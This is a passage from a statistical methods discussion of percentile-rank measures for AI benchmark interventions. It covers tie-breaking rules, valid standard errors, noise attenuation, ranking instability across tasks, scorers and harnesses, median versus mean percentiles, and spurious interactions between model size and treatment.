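Chetverikov and Wilhelm prove in *Inference for rank-rank regressions* that the rule for ranking ties can change the estimand as well as the margin of error. In one example, their data record the education of Indian fathers and sons in only seven levels. For sons born around 1950, the slope between the two generations' ranks was close to 1 under the highest-rank rule and 0.42 under the lowest-rank rule. Mobility in India therefore appears far lower than in the United States under the highest-rank rule, but higher under the lowest-rank rule.

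Chetverikov and Wilhelm see no substantive reason to prefer one tie rule over another in such regressions. For a yes-or-no treatment, the symmetry of the middle rule is a good reason to choose it. No rule can recover differences that the test did not measure, so if most models score 100%, the evaluator needs harder prompts.

### Why the usual margin of error is wrong

A percentile calculated from a sample is an estimate, because a different sample of models would give the same score a different percentile. Chetverikov and Wilhelm show that this sampling error doesn't become negligible as the sample grows. The usual regression formulas ignore it, so their standard errors can be too large or too small. In the 2024 version of their paper, a simulation based on American income data produced standard errors up to 60% too large and up to 20% too small. Their theory also covers regressions in which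 only the outcome is a rank, as is usual in studies of interventions.

For a yes-or-no treatment with *n*₁ treated and *n*₀ untreated models, the correct variance in large samples is

Var[F₀(Z₁)]/*n*₁ + Var[F₁(Z₀)]/*n*₀

This formula uses each model's percentile in the opposite group, whereas the usual one uses its percentile in the whole pool. If treated models always outscore untreated ones, the estimate is 50 points in every sample, so its true standard error is zero. With four models in each group, the usual formula still gives a standard error of about 11 points.

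With equal numbers of treated and untreated models, the usual standard error is about 18% too small if the intervention puts half the treated models above all the untreated ones and the other half below them. This is the more worrying error for safety research, because it makes the estimate look too precise when an intervention has very mixed results.

*csranks* (2024) describes software that calculates valid standard errors for regressions with ranks. An analyst can also use the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original data and measures how much the estimate varies. Chetverikov and Wilhelm stress that the ranks must be recomputed in each new sample, and that resampling the original percentiles isn't enough. If the models come in families, the analyst should resample whole families, since the standard method assumes independent units.

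### Noise makes an intervention look weaker

Random error lowers the rank-ATE but not the expected raw effect. In the earlier example, it reduced the rank-ATE from 26 to 19 percentile points. The reduction depends on the length of the test.

The table shows this for models that answer about 80% of questions correctly. Their true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the intervention raises every score by 2 points.

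| Number of questions | Standard deviation of noise | Expected raw effect | Rank-ATE, percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 2 | 26.0 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 2 | 23.6 |
| 400 | 2 | 2 | 19.1 |
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 12.4 |

On a test of 100 questions, the intervention looks less than half as strong as it would on a test with unlimited questions. The actual reduction may be somewhat smaller when all the models answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers every model's score and has less effect on their ranking.

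If the normal distribution is a reasonable approximation, the analyst can correct for the noise by converting the share of pairs won into standard deviations, multiplying by √(1 + noise variance/true variance), and converting the result back to a share. For the 400-question test, a share of 69.1% corresponds to 0.5 standard deviations. Multiplying by √2 gives 0.71, which corresponds to a share of 76% without noise.

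Noise has a different effect when an intervention helps some models and hurts others. In an earlier example, nine tenths of the models gained 2 points and one tenth lost 30, which gave a rank-ATE of +5.0 percentile points. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, about what a 25-question test produces for models near 50%, would reduce this to roughly zero, because the noise hides the small gains much more than the large losses.

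### How stable are the ranks?

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how much luck affects rankings on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly re-ranking the models on random samples of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-engineering tasks, they compared 173 models. Two tied for first place with 79.2%, but each came first in only about 30% of the samples. Their plausible ranks ran from first to sixth, and 13 models formed a top tier whose order remained uncertain. Each sample contained only about 270 tasks, so the method may exaggerate the uncertainty in ranking models that differ slightly.

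This instability matters less for averaging percentiles than for naming a winner. In a pool of 173 models, dropping from first to sixth lowers a model's score by less than 3 percentile points.

Selection is the larger danger for research on interventions. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck inflated the leaders' scores by 0.9 points, slightly more than the median margin by which new models took the lead in 2025 (0.8 points). A team that tries several versions of a training method and reports the best one will overstate its benefit in the same way. The team can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of tasks and measuring its effect on another.

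How certain a ranking looks also depends on what the analyst wants to generalise to. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, used results for 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, with 100 questions per subject and 100 prompt wordings. When they treated each of the 570,000 answers per model as a separate observation, every model's rank looked certain. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger set, several models' ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. When they treated the prompt wordings as the sample instead, the ranks looked almost as certain as in the first analysis.

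For an intervention, the sample of models usually matters most. If a training method's effects vary between models, even 570,000 answers per model can't show how well it would work on a sixteenth model.

Adding prompts to a safety benchmark can't remove disagreements about what counts as unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell took the prompts from five safety benchmarks and scored the responses with each benchmark's scoring method. All five scorers judged the same responses, so differences between them couldn't come from random variation in the responses. On one set of prompts, the benchmark's own scorer judged 97.4% of responses unsafe, while the other four judged between about 12% and 45% unsafe.

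After excluding that scorer, they ranked the 13 models under the remaining 20 combinations. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest, but a model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places, or more than 60 percentile points. The three models with the least stable ranks were all fine-tuned for finance or medicine. This is a problem for research on interventions, which often compares fine-tuned models. The sample is small, but evaluators have good reason to score treated and untreated models with several methods and check whether the effect keeps its sign.

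Agents add another source of variation, because their results depend on the harness as well as the model. Hardy and colleagues analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated the reliability of their rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings meant to reflect the model regardless of harness.

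Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise those model reliabilities by at most 0.097, because more tasks average out only the errors that vary from task to task. If the advantages particular models get from particular harnesses vary as much as the models' underlying abilities, then with two harnesses, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, however many tasks the researcher adds. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one did much more, raising the projected reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

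A researcher who wants to know whether an intervention improves a model in general should therefore test the model with and without the intervention in several harnesses. Testing in one harness is reasonable for a company that sells the model only with that harness.

### Mean and median percentiles across benchmarks

If every model has a score on every benchmark, an intervention's effect on the mean percentile is the average of its effects on the individual benchmarks. Nothing similar holds for the median percentile, which the rank-clippies leaderboard uses. Suppose an intervention changes a model's percentiles on three benchmarks from 20, 50 and 80 to 45, 50 and 95. The mean rises from 50 to 63.3, but the median stays at 50.

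The median and the mean can also move in opposite directions. If the percentiles become 5, 55 and 60, the median rises to 55 while the mean falls to 40.

The average of the models' medians also depends on whether the same models do well on every benchmark. Suppose that on each of three benchmarks, one of three treated models is at the 90th percentile and the other two are at the 30th. If the same model leads each time, the medians are 90, 30 and 30, which average 50. If a different model leads each time, all three medians are 30, so their average is 30. Each benchmark has the same set of percentiles in both cases, and the average of the models' mean percentiles is 50 in both.

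If one faulty benchmark might distort the mean, an analyst can calculate the effect on each benchmark and take the median. In the first example, the changes are +25, 0 and +15, so the median is +15. The median ignores the size of the most extreme changes, so readers should also be able to see the separate effects.

### When equal gains look unequal

Evaluators often ask whether an intervention works better on small models than on large ones. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction, and percentiles can create one where the raw scores show none. Suppose half the models of each size receive a training treatment that adds five points to their scores. Within each size, all the treated models now outscore the untreated ones, but every large model still outscores every small one.

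| Models in the pool | Gain, small models | Gain, large models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 small, 100 large | 25 | 25 |
| 150 small, 50 large | 37.5 | 12.5 |

The gains are in percentile points. In the second pool, the training appears three times as effective on small models, only because more of the pool scores in their range. Chetverikov and Wilhelm describe a similar problem with regional comparisons of income. Adding the same amount to every income in one region doesn't change the order within that region, but it can change the slope when incomes are ranked nationally.

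In 1981, William Conover and Ronald Iman proposed replacing data with ranks and then applying the usual statistical methods. This works well for many simple comparisons, but later critics found that it could produce false interactions. In 1991, G. L. Thompson analysed designs with two factors, such as model size and treatment, and equal group sizes. The test for an interaction was valid in large samples if only one factor had an effect or if each factor had exactly two levels. Otherwise, a large enough sample could make a false interaction look highly significant.

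The first row of the table meets Thompson's condition, with two sizes and two treatments in equal numbers. Adding a third size can break the pattern even when the groups stay equal. Suppose training raises small models from about 40 to 45, medium ones from 45 to 50 and large ones from 80 to 85, with very little variation within each group. The gains are then 25, 25 and 16.7 percentile points. The small and medium models gain more because treated small models and untreated medium ones both score about 45, which makes that part of the scale more crowded.

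Lei's theorem on controls covers the overall treatment coefficient but not the interaction terms, so it doesn't solve this problem. Ranking small and large models separately would remove the effect of having unequal numbers of each. Differences in spread between the two groups would still matter, because the same raw gain produces a larger percentile gain among models of similar ability.

Another remedy, aligned ranks, subtracts the estimated effects of size and treatment from the raw scores and then ranks what remains. This reduces the risk of false interactions, but it relies on the distances between raw scores, which percentiles were adopted to avoid.

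Raw scores don't settle the question either, because equal gains in percent correct are unequal in log-odds. Evaluators should therefore check whether a difference in gains between small and large models appears on more than one scale. A difference in direction is much more robust, because if training raises every small model's score and lowers every large model's, it does so under any strictly increasing rescaling.
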